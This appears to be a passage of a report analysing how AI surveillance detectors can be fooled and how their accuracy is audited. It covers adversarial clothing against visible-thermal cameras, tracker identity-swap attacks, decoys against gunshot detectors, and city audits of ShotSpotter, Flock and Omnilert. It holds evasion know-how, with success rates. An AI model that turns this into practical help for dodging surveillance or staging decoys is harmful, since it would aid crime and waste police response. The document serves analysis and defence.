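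Wang and colleagues did not train a version without augmentation, so the result doesn't show whether the altered copies helped. Maher found that the sound of real gunfire varies most between positions in front of the gun and behind it, and changing a recording's speed or pitch does little to imitate that difference. Recordings of a few more guns from many directions might add more useful variety than thousands of altered copies.

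### Simulated scenes and the gap to real ones

Simulation can provide viewpoints and conditions that nobody has recorded. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues review its use in training object detectors, especially on military images, which are often scarce. In one study they describe, adding a large set of simulated images to a small set of real photographs of military vehicles improved detection, and more varied simulated images improved it further. Other researchers have used image generators to insert extra vehicles into real drone photographs, which helps when one type of vehicle is rare in the training data.

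A detector can also learn features that exist only in the simulation, such as unnaturally clean edges or the same lighting on every object. Hofmeijer and colleagues use the term *synthetic-to-real gap* for the problems that arise when a model trained on synthetic images has to work on real ones. A hypothetical detector trained on simulated people might find 95% of them in new simulated images but only 70% in real photographs. More simulated images of the same kind might raise the first figure to 98% without changing the second, so a score on simulated images can't show that the training worked.

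Mixing simulated images with real ones is a common way to reduce the errors caused by differences between the two. Some methods instead train the model to ignore those differences. This is harder for object detection than for labelling whole images, because most of a picture is background. The model may learn to treat real and simulated backgrounds alike without doing the same for the small figure of a person.

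Some recent methods use written descriptions, such as "at night" or "in fog", to add variety to training data. They rely on models that learned from captioned pictures, mostly ordinary colour photographs. Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that what such a model has learned about night or fog may not match what a thermal camera records.

Simulation is also useful for controlled tests. A developer can change only the camera height or only the weather and see when detection fails, which is almost impossible with recordings from a real street. Yuan and Zhang used rendered scenes in much the same way to map where patches work.

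A defender could also train on simulated attacks, since designers of adversarial clothing already dress 3D models in their patterns. But simulated attacks differ from real ones too. The outfit that Zhou and colleagues designed stayed effective throughout far fewer real videos than simulated ones. A detector trained on the simulated videos would learn from clothing that works better than real clothing, and perhaps for different reasons. To test the retrained detector, researchers would need to design real clothing against it and film that clothing with a real camera.

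## Combining sensors, frames and human checks

Even a well-trained detector misses some attacks, so many security systems add further checks, such as a second sensor, later video frames or a person who reviews alerts. The usual argument is that an attacker then has to fool every check at once. How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail independently and on what the system does when they disagree.

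### The arithmetic of a second sensor

Suppose that sensors A and B each miss 10% of attacks. The chance that both miss the same attack is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Suppose sensors A and B each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, B misses 10% of the attacks that get past A, so the pair misses 1% of all attacks. If B misses half of the attacks that get past A, the pair misses 5%. If the same attacks defeat both sensors, the pair misses 10% and the second sensor adds no protection.

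The system also needs a rule for combining the sensors. Suppose that each one also raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet hours. (All these figures are invented.)

| Rule | Attacks missed, independent failures | Attacks missed, shared failures | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two alarms | 1% | 10% | 9.75% | 5% |
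| Both must alarm | 19% | 10% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Two of three must alarm | 2.8% | 10% | 0.7% | 5% |

If two sensors fail independently, accepting an alarm from either one cuts misses to a tenth of a single sensor's rate but nearly doubles false alarms. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles misses. A majority vote among three sensors reduces both errors compared with a single sensor, but requires buying a third sensor.

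The rule also determines which attack is harder. If either sensor can raise the alarm, an attacker must fool both to hide but only one to cause a false alarm. If both must agree, the reverse is true. With two sensors, the argument that an attacker must fool every check therefore holds for only one of these attacks.

Error rates from ordinary use don't show how often two sensors will fail together under attack. Darkness affects an ordinary camera but not a thermal one, so the two may rarely fail at the same time in normal conditions, but an attacker tries to make both fail at once.

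### Visible and thermal cameras together

Ordinary cameras record visible light and thermal cameras record heat, so some attacks on one don't affect the other. A printed pattern or a life-size photograph of a person mostly disappears in a thermal image. The false pedestrians that Bhupathiraju and colleagues created inside thermal cameras would not appear in an ordinary camera's picture. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the two images as a warning sign. At night, though, an ordinary camera may capture very little, so the images will often disagree even when there is no attack.

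Many systems use a *fused* detector, which combines data from an ordinary camera and a thermal one. It may combine the two images before analysing them, combine the features extracted from each, or merge two sets of candidate boxes at the end. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used an outfit to attack all three designs, as well as a pair of separate detectors. Some areas of the outfit carry a pattern for the ordinary camera, while others change how the wearer looks to the thermal camera.

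The physical test used five volunteers and covered all viewing angles, distances from 2 to 15 metres, and indoor and outdoor scenes. The table shows how often each detector missed the volunteers across a total of 5,220 image pairs.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random two-sensor pattern | Earlier two-sensor patch | Optimised outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused, images combined | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
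| Fused, features combined | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Fused, boxes combined | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Separate, visible only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Separate, thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The random pattern had almost no effect, so the optimisation accounts for nearly all of the outfit's success. A single outfit can defeat both kinds of camera, and the results suggest that fusion may be the weaker way to combine them.

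If either of the separate detectors could raise the alarm, the wearer would escape only when both failed. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often both failed in the physical test, but the detectors' separate failure rates mean it must be between 26% and 61% of the time, or 39% if the failures were independent. Even 61% is lower than the failure rate of any of the fused detectors, though the comparison is imperfect because the fused detectors also missed more people in ordinary clothes. They also don't report false-alarm counts, and an either-sensor rule would probably raise more false alarms.

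The separate pair also did well in digital tests, where outfits designed for one of the fused detectors hid the wearer from it in at most 1% of images. However, an outfit designed against all four systems together hid the wearer from the pair in 96% of images, and from four other systems it wasn't designed against in 76% to 99%. A defender therefore can't rely on the attacker planning for the wrong kind of fusion. The attack still had a success rate of at least 70% against eight defences, including PAD, NAPGuard and Jedi.

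*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer activates it. Within 50 seconds, it shows one pattern to an ordinary camera and another to a thermal one. The researchers report a success rate above 80% in physical tests. In digital tests, the rate was 80% to 89% on one set of thermal images but only 38% to 54% on one set of ordinary photographs. The two sets showed different people in different scenes, so the digital results don't measure how often both detectors would miss the same person. If these rates carried over to a paired system, the ordinary camera alone would still detect about half of the wearers.

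Fusion also adds a weakness that separate detectors lack, because it generally assumes that the two images line up. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) exploited this by moving the target in the infrared image but not in the visible one. The detector then combined the target's visible features with infrared background. The researchers shifted the smallest targets by at most 12 pixels in each direction and the largest by at most 48, and combined the shift with a camouflaged patch.

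They made the shift by editing the infrared image, which somebody standing in front of the cameras cannot do. Similar mismatches can occur naturally if the cameras record at slightly different moments. Somebody running at 5 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in a fiftieth of a second. At a distance of 5 metres, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is a shift of 20 pixels. Such a shift might or might not hide a runner without the patch, but an operator could test this.

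### When tracking recovers a missed person

Tracking links detections over time, so a system can treat a series of boxes as one person. Most trackers predict where each person will be in the next frame, usually by assuming steady movement, and match those predictions with the new boxes. A person keeps the same identity number as long as the matches continue.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that a tracker with typical settings for video at 30 frames a second keeps a person on record for 60 frames without a detection. It starts tracking somebody new only after detecting them steadily for six frames. To make the tracker drop someone, a hiding attack therefore has to work for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds. If frames were independent, an attack that succeeded in 98% of them would do this only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30).

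The same settings can help an attacker whom the system is not yet tracking. In real clips, an outfit by Zhou and colleagues hid its wearer in 86% of frames. If detections were independent from frame to frame, a tracker already following the wearer would almost never go two seconds without a detection. But if the person was already wearing the outfit when they walked into view, the detector would hardly ever find them in six frames in a row, and the tracker might never register them. A system that reacted to any single detection would catch them, but it would also react to the stray errors that the six-frame rule filters out.

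Frames in a real clip are far from independent, because neighbouring ones show nearly the same pose, light and angle. The wearer was hidden in 86% of frames. If frames were independent, only about 1% of 30-frame clips would hide the wearer throughout, but 40% of the real clips did. That is about the rate expected from roughly six independent frames. Extra frames per second are therefore likely to help less than a longer view or a second camera angle.

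Letting a tracker draw on more earlier frames has similar limits. *See No Evil* (2025) studied trackers that follow whoever matches a written description, such as people wearing trousers. With more frames, the trackers resisted brief interference much better but ran more slowly. The extra frames stopped helping when the attack persisted, probably because corrupted frames came to dominate the tracker's memory.

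### When the tracker itself is the target

An attacker can also leave the person detectable but disrupt how the tracker links detections from frame to frame. Jia and colleagues tested this digitally on 20 driving videos. Their attack replaced the correct box with a slightly shifted one, so the tracker calculated a false direction of movement and followed it away from the real object. Attacking three frames was enough for nearly 100% success, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object.

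Patterns made to defeat a detector seldom make a tracker change the identity it assigns to a person. In *PapMOT*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how many identity changes they caused, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Against the tracker ByteTrack on one collection of pedestrian videos, the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues scored 7%, while a patch designed to create a false box overlapping the wearer's real one scored 80%.

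The researchers also printed their patches on boards 50 centimetres wide. In their demonstrations, the wearer's identity number changed within 30 frames, while plain white, plain black and photographic boards did not change it. The patches worked only between about 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera, and generally within 15 degrees of straight ahead. In one demonstration, the tracker also registered a stationary board as a pedestrian, which is a false alarm. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

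Some identity attacks need no pattern. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) exploits the tracker's assumption that people move steadily. If someone close to another pedestrian abruptly changes speed, the tracker's predicted position for one of them can be closer to the other, and the matching step may swap their identities. The detector works correctly throughout, so defences against patches don't help.

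The researchers filmed such attempts from a rooftop and ran six trackers on the footage. For comparison, they filmed pairs of people whose paths crossed without an attack. The table shows how often the trackers transferred an identity to the wrong person.

| Tracker | Compares appearance | Similar clothes: attack / no attack | Different clothes: attack / no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 30% / 8% | 32.5% / 6% |
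| ByteTrack | No | 40% / 12% | 30% / 8% |
| OC-SORT | No | 27.5% / 6% | 32.5% / 6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 45% / 14% | 22.5% / 10% |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 6.5% / 4% | 5% / 2% |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Comparing people's appearance helped some trackers much more than others. StrongSORT's perfect result may also be partly due to the attackers' limited skill. In a simulation where software calculated the attacker's movements, the attack succeeded against StrongSORT in 84% of trials, although the two simulated people looked identical. Wang and colleagues suggest adding depth information, for example from several cameras, because two people who overlap in one image may be metres apart.

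When two people's identities are swapped, an alarm that reports anyone inside a fence still works, because the detector finds both people. But a system that follows a particular suspect may end up following a bystander. The sound attack on drone cameras by Li and colleagues could have the same effect.

### Gunshot detectors that need a second signal

A gunshot usually produces a flash as well as a bang, and some indoor detectors use an infrared sensor and a microphone to detect both. The flash arrives almost instantly and the sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so at 17 metres the bang should follow the flash by a twentieth of a second. Checking this delay, like multilateration, tests whether the signals fit a single source.

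If the detector requires both a flash and a bang, a slammed door or a recording from a loudspeaker should not trigger it, because neither produces a flash. A firework produces both, with the right delay between them, so the detector would have to distinguish it from a gunshot by finer details, such as how the brightness rises and falls.

Requiring both a microphone and an infrared sensor to detect a shot means missing more shots. Sound travels around corners, but an infrared sensor generally needs a view of the flash or its reflection. Suppose the microphone detects 95% of shots and the infrared sensor 80%. If their failures were independent, requiring both would catch only 76%. A building could instead warn its staff after a bang alone and lock doors automatically only after both signals.

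A low false-alarm count isn't enough to show that such a detector works, because one that misses many shots could have the same count. An informative independent test would include live fire from places the infrared sensor cannot see, months of ordinary building noise, and decoys that flash and bang. The Pittsburgh trial of ShotSpotter tested outdoor microphones, so it can't replace such a test.

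### What a human reviewer can catch

Requiring a human reviewer to confirm every alert is like requiring a second sensor to alarm as well. Review can remove false alarms but cannot recover an event the model missed.

Reviewers are most useful where people and models make different mistakes, as with the dog bark that an AI model described as gunfire. A guard can also see a person whose patterned outfit fools a detector. Zhu and colleagues, who designed the misalignment attack, note that people immediately notice the stark patterns on earlier patches for paired cameras. But without an alert, the guard may have no reason to look. The T-shirt by Long and colleagues would also look ordinary to a guard who saw the wearer before activation.

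Human reviewers are much less help when the signal itself is convincing, as it may be with a firework, a recording of a real shot or a realistic toy gun on a screen. Replaying the clip adds little in these cases. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as footage from a nearby camera, a witness or a call to somebody at the scene, but has little time to get it if police are to receive an alert within a minute.

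A reviewer's record on ordinary errors can therefore be misleading. Suppose that reviewers see 100 false alerts a month, mostly caused by helicopters and slammed doors, and reject 90. An attacker then adds 20 decoys, of which the reviewers reject only five. False alerts that get through rise from 10 to 25, yet the reviewers still reject 79% of all false alerts. A flood of decoys could also leave reviewers less time for each alert.

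A correct rejection also has to reach everyone who saw the original alert. In 2025, police confronted a student at a Maryland school after reviewers had already cancelled a false gun alert.

To find hidden events, reviewers would have to examine material that raised no alert. Checking clips at random is slow. If one clip in 10,000 contains a hidden intruder and a guard watches 100 random clips a day, the first discovery will take 100 days on average. Reviewers would do better to start with clips in which only one of the two cameras reported a person, although an outfit that fools both cameras would produce no such clips.

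## Records from systems in use: audits, false alerts and decoys

City records of gunshot detector alerts show what police officers found, so estimating from them how often the detector was right takes some care. Someone who tests a detector with live fire knows when each shot happened, but an officer who answers an alert has to work out afterwards whether a gun was fired, and any witnesses may have left by then.

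### What officers found

By June 2023, New York's police had paid $45.4 million for ShotSpotter. They answered 940 of its alerts that month, according to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. Police confirmed 122 as shootings, from evidence such as bullet casings, video, victims or witnesses. They judged 47 unfounded, meaning that something else, such as firecrackers, had made the noise. For the other 771, officers found no evidence that settled whether shots had been fired.

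In the eight months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%. They did not choose the months at random, so these figures can't be generalized to the whole contract.

San José began a trial of a rival system from Flock Safety in February 2023. The city reports every year on the accuracy of technologies that collect personal information, according to its *Annual Data Usage Report for Gunshot Detection Technology*. Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) gives the results for the trial's first four months and for the period after Flock recalibrated its sensors in July 2023.

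| System and period | Alerts | Confirmed gunfire | Confirmed false | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter, New York, June 2023 | 940 | 13% | 5% | 82% |
| Flock, San José, first four months | 123 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Flock, San José, after recalibration | – | 81% | 7% | 12% |

Among alerts on which police reached a verdict, 40% of Flock's early alerts in San José were false, compared with 28% of ShotSpotter's in New York. The share of all alerts found to be false was about seven times as high for Flock, mainly because police reached a verdict on 84% of alerts in San José and only 18% in New York. Officers in San José may have had more time for each alert, since they had about one a day and New York had about 31. The two departments may also have set different standards for calling an alert confirmed.

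The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counted 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. The report gives this as 9.1% of all alerts, and it is 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

In *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021), the statement accompanying the Chicago Office of Inspector General's report, a deputy inspector said the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value". The office did not present its findings as an error rate. It could match only 2.1% of alerts to a documented police stop, and said that if poor record-keeping was part of the reason, it was also making the system harder to judge.

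### Why an unconfirmed alert may still be real

When the New York audit came out, CBS News reported "false alarms 87% of the time". That figure is the sum of the 82% of alerts that police could not confirm and the 5% that they judged unfounded. If police were right about the alerts they confirmed and those they judged unfounded, the share of false alerts in June 2023 could have been anywhere from 5% to 87%.

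SoundThinking makes the same objection to critics who cite the Chicago report. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* lists reasons officers may find nothing after real gunfire. They may arrive late or have little time to search, the shooter may pick up the casings, and victims and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk.

Emergency calls provide some evidence for this. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group that opposed ShotSpotter in a Chicago court case, had counted more than 40,000 police responses to alerts in 21 months as "unfounded" because the dispatch records showed no gun crime. ShotSpotter then paid a consultancy, Edgeworth Analytics, to review that study. The resulting *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* found that only 49% of police responses to 911 calls reporting a person shot ended with a gun-related code, both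 in districts with ShotSpotter and in those without it. The code describes what officers found on arrival, and nobody updates it if a victim later turns up at a hospital. Where the dispatch records showed no crime, the typical response to an alert lasted 12 minutes, including travel.

The payment matters less here than the method, which anyone with the dispatch records can repeat. Some callers may have been mistaken, but it is hard to believe that half were.

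The Chicago result depends on two unknown numbers:

share of alerts with evidence = share of alerts that were real × share of real shootings that leave evidence

The left side is 10.9% if we ignore the occasional gun crime that police come across by chance. The table shows how much the answer changes with the last term.

| If police find evidence after this share of real shootings | This share of alerts was real |
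|---|---|
| 49% | 22% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 11% | 99% |

The first row uses the figure from the calls about a person shot. Shots that hit nobody probably leave less evidence, so for ordinary alerts 49% is likely too high and 22% too low. SoundThinking's claim that only 0.5% of alerts are false requires something close to the last row, where police find evidence after one real shooting in nine. The Chicago data can't show which row is closest. A city with good camera coverage around some of its sensors could find out by checking how often officers find evidence of shootings that a camera recorded.

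SoundThinking also argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, because it comes with a recording, a time and a place. Those details can document a real shot, but the alert would include them even if the classifier and the reviewer had both labelled a firework as gunfire, so it can't confirm its own accuracy.

The company also argues that police would stop trusting a system that kept sending them on pointless calls. New York's experience partly contradicts this. Officers there spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that they couldn't confirm or that proved unfounded, yet the department still wanted to renew the contract. It said the system helps officers reach victims sooner and locates shootings more accurately than a 911 call. The audit offers some support for the system's value, since nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings that month.

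### Where the 97% comes from

ShotSpotter (2021), as the company was then called, replied to a critical news story by describing its alerts as 97% accurate "based on customers reporting back to the company". Customers report possible errors, the company decides which of them were errors, and every alert that nobody questions counts as correct.

The company has paid for audits of this figure. Edgeworth Analytics' *Shotspotter 2022 Accuracy Study* (2022) reports 97.59% accuracy for 2019 and 2020, and Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* gives 97.69% for 2019 to 2021. The auditors checked the company's records and calculations. They did not establish what had made each noise, which would have been a huge task because the company sent 291,726 alerts in 2021 alone.

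A count of this kind can fall far short even if nobody lies or miscounts. Suppose that a city receives 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are false. Officers can prove the mistake in 50 cases, because they find firework remains or a witness who saw a car backfire. They report ten of these to the company and simply move on to the next call in the other 40. The published false-alert rate is then 1%, although the true rate is 20%.

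New York's records suggest that something like this happens. At a rate of 0.5%, about five of the 940 alerts in June 2023 would have been false. Police judged 47 to be unfounded, about ten times as many, and could not resolve another 771. The comparison is rough because 0.5% is an average across all the company's customers over several years, and one month in one city may be unusual.

Edgeworth Analytics concede that customers vary a great deal in how diligently they report errors, but found that the accuracy rate hardly depended on diligence. This is a reasonable check for errors that customers know about and don't report. It misses errors that even the most diligent customer can't recognise, which are probably the larger group.

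The computer scientists Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) criticise the figure more broadly. They argue that it lacks scientific rigour, and that nobody has required SoundThinking to document how its method performs as conditions change or to submit its results to enough independent review. The company rejects much of this criticism, and its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) answers "Not true" to the charge that it has never published results from validation testing. The live-fire trial in Pittsburgh is a published test, but it did not measure how often other noises set the system off.

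### A target that false alerts can raise

New York's contract sets a performance target of 90%, which the city calculates as

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings classified as something else)

False alerts, including any that an attacker causes, raise the system's performance score because they add equally to the numerator and the denominator. In February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and misclassified five, for a score of 78%. If fireworks had set off another 165 alerts that month, the score would have been 90%.

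The formula also counts every alert, whether or not police confirmed a shooting, but counts a missed shooting only if police confirmed it. The auditors found that at most a fifth of alerts across the city were confirmed shootings in any month they sampled. At that rate, 21 of Manhattan's 105 alerts would have been confirmed shootings, and the system would have caught 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%.

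The contractual score rose while the share of confirmed alerts fell. Manhattan missed the target in eight months of 2022, but every borough scored above 90% in the first half of 2023. The citywide share of confirmed alerts was 20% and 17% in the two months of 2022 that the auditors examined, and 8% to 13% in the first half of 2023. A lower threshold for sending alerts would produce both changes, but that explanation is only a suspicion, because a change in the season or in how officers investigated might also produce them.

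The New York City Comptroller's office later refused to register the contract's renewal. It says in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that the contract gives the company a significant incentive to over-report, with no penalty for false alerts. SoundThinking calls the general claim that it has no contractual liability for false alerts "absolutely false". Other cities' contracts may well differ, but New York's formula has no term for false alerts.

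Missed shots enter the records only when somebody reports them, so the 30 known failures in Manhattan that February are a minimum. In June 2023, 73% of the confirmed shootings that ShotSpotter detected also led to a 911 call. If callers reported missed shootings equally often, the total number of failures would be about 41. The Chicago report cites a much lower estimate from Washington, DC, where residents called 911 after only 12.4% of shootings. At that rate, the total would be about 240.

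Neither rate is reliable. In New York, a 911 call could be why police confirmed a shooting, which pushes the 73% up. The Washington estimate relies on ShotSpotter data, so any false alerts in that data would push the 12.4% down. The target also covers only unsuppressed gunfire outdoors, so missing a shot from a gun with a silencer, perhaps the simplest hiding attack, can't lower the score.

### A Doritos bag in Baltimore County

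Records from camera detectors are different because someone can look at the image afterwards. The best-documented false alert came from Omnilert, a program that searches footage from existing cameras for guns. Baltimore County, Maryland, has used it in its schools since 2023.

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He put the empty bag in his pocket, and minutes later several police officers arrived and pointed guns at him, The Baltimore Banner reported. They handcuffed and searched him and found only the bag.

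Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the alert, which Omnilert issued at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, which was 17 minutes after the cancellation, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

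According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not just to the bag. The hand was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone, which made it easy to overlook the separate message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

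Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector recommended reviewing that number, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The district said it had trained its administrators before the system went live, but the inspector could not verify this because there were no attendance logs.

The inspector also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and ignores race. Allen is Black, and in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, his grandfather said he still believed the system picks out Black people. The inspector's reasoning describes what the software is designed to look for, but a detector with no information about race can still make more mistakes with some people than others, for example if a dark object stands out less against darker skin. Only a comparison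 of error rates would show whether this one does.

The district's overall figures raise the same difficulty as the gunshot audits. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects flagged by the software. Of the alerts that the service passed on to the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so fewer than four in every 10,000 flagged objects required one. The others weren't all errors, because some were replica guns or objects that deserved a second look.

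Four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The students' allegations have not been tested in court. They allege that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert, that the principal sent on a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active, and that police unlawfully stopped and searched them. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, reports that the complaint accuses school officials of having "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols". The students want damages and a court order against using such systems in the county until it has proper procedures for checking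 alerts and passing on cancellations.

The complaint alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives, which goes further than the inspector's finding about calls to the police. It also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If so, this shows why a score is not a probability, since far fewer than 90% of the alerts that reached the schools involved a real threat.

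The Omnilert false alert was accidental, but it suggests that an attacker may be able to trigger a camera detector with an ordinary object held in the wrong way, without an optimised pattern. Reviewers correctly cancelled the alert, but this did not stop the police response. The Lawyers' Committee proposes sending cancellations automatically to the dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. Both measures would help equally against accidents and attacks.

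Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged miss. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville. Another student, who was injured there, alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. The injured student also alleges that the company did not properly disclose how camera position, lighting, distance and the visible portion of a weapon limit the system. No court has ruled on these claims yet. The alleged miss came to light because the shooter fired the gun. If the shooter had only carried it past the camera and taken it home, there would probably be no record of the miss.

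### Why the audits cannot count attacks

New York's three categories describe what officers found, not why somebody made the noise. If a person lights a firework to draw police away from somewhere else, and officers find the remains, they classify the alert as unfounded, as they would for a firework at a party. If the same person plays a recording of a gunshot and leaves with the loudspeaker, police count the alert among the 771 unconfirmed ones, along with real shots whose casings somebody picked up. Spoofing could therefore account for none or many of the 818 alerts that police did not confirm that month, and a larger sample would not narrow that range.

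The extra data that the Comptroller asked the police to publish, such as missed shootings, officer hours and response times, would not show whether a false alert was deliberate. Investigators would need to record the probable cause of each false alert and any sign that it was deliberate. Such signs might include repeated alerts from one spot or alerts that coincide with a crime elsewhere. Two recordings from different days that match almost perfectly would be stronger evidence, because real shots vary, even from the same gun.

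Decoys can also waste more police time than ordinary false alerts. In New York, officers spent an average of 20 minutes on alerts they judged unfounded and 32 minutes on alerts they could not resolve. A decoy that leaves no trace is therefore likely to take longer to investigate than a firework.

The Chicago inspector also found reports in which officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or patting down someone there. Anyone who could cause repeated false alerts in a neighbourhood might therefore change how police treat its residents, even after officers have finished responding to the alerts.

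Deliberate deception is common in war, but evidence from it is difficult to apply to security detectors. Both armies in Ukraine have put out dummy weapons, including inflatable ones. A missile strike on a dummy shows that the decoy fooled a person or a machine, but not which. If an operator picked the target from drone video and entered its coordinates, the strike is evidence about human eyesight and judgement under pressure. It is evidence about automated recognition only if software identified the dummy as a weapon, and even then a person may have made the final choice. A decoy that survives is also ambiguous, because the enemy may have recognised it, never seen it, or had better targets. Learning anything about a detector from these cases would require its output for each decoy and for real vehicles in similar conditions.

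Vendors can more easily run such a comparison because they have the detectors and the recordings, but SoundThinking's public answers rely on its customer figures instead. *Is the system is easily fooled by other loud noises* cites the company's filters, its reviewers and the 97% figure. *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* answers the question about tests for false alerts with the 0.5% rate, without describing a test.

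San José's figures are the closest thing here to a before-and-after result from a working system. The share of alerts confirmed as false fell from 34% to 7% after Flock recalibrated its sensors. This is a large improvement for the officers who answer the alerts, but recalibration is not the same as retraining on varied or simulated attacks. A higher detection threshold alone could have produced the drop. If so, the system would also miss more real shots, which the share of false alerts doesn't measure. The two periods also fell in different seasons, so the number of fireworks may have differed.

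Laboratory studies have found that retraining can make a detector harder to fool, at least for attacks like those in its training data. To show the same for a commercial product, a vendor would have to run the old and new versions on the same recordings, including decoys and disguised shots that neither version was trained on, and publish the misses and false alarms of both. None of the accuracy rates that these cities and companies quote comes from such a test.
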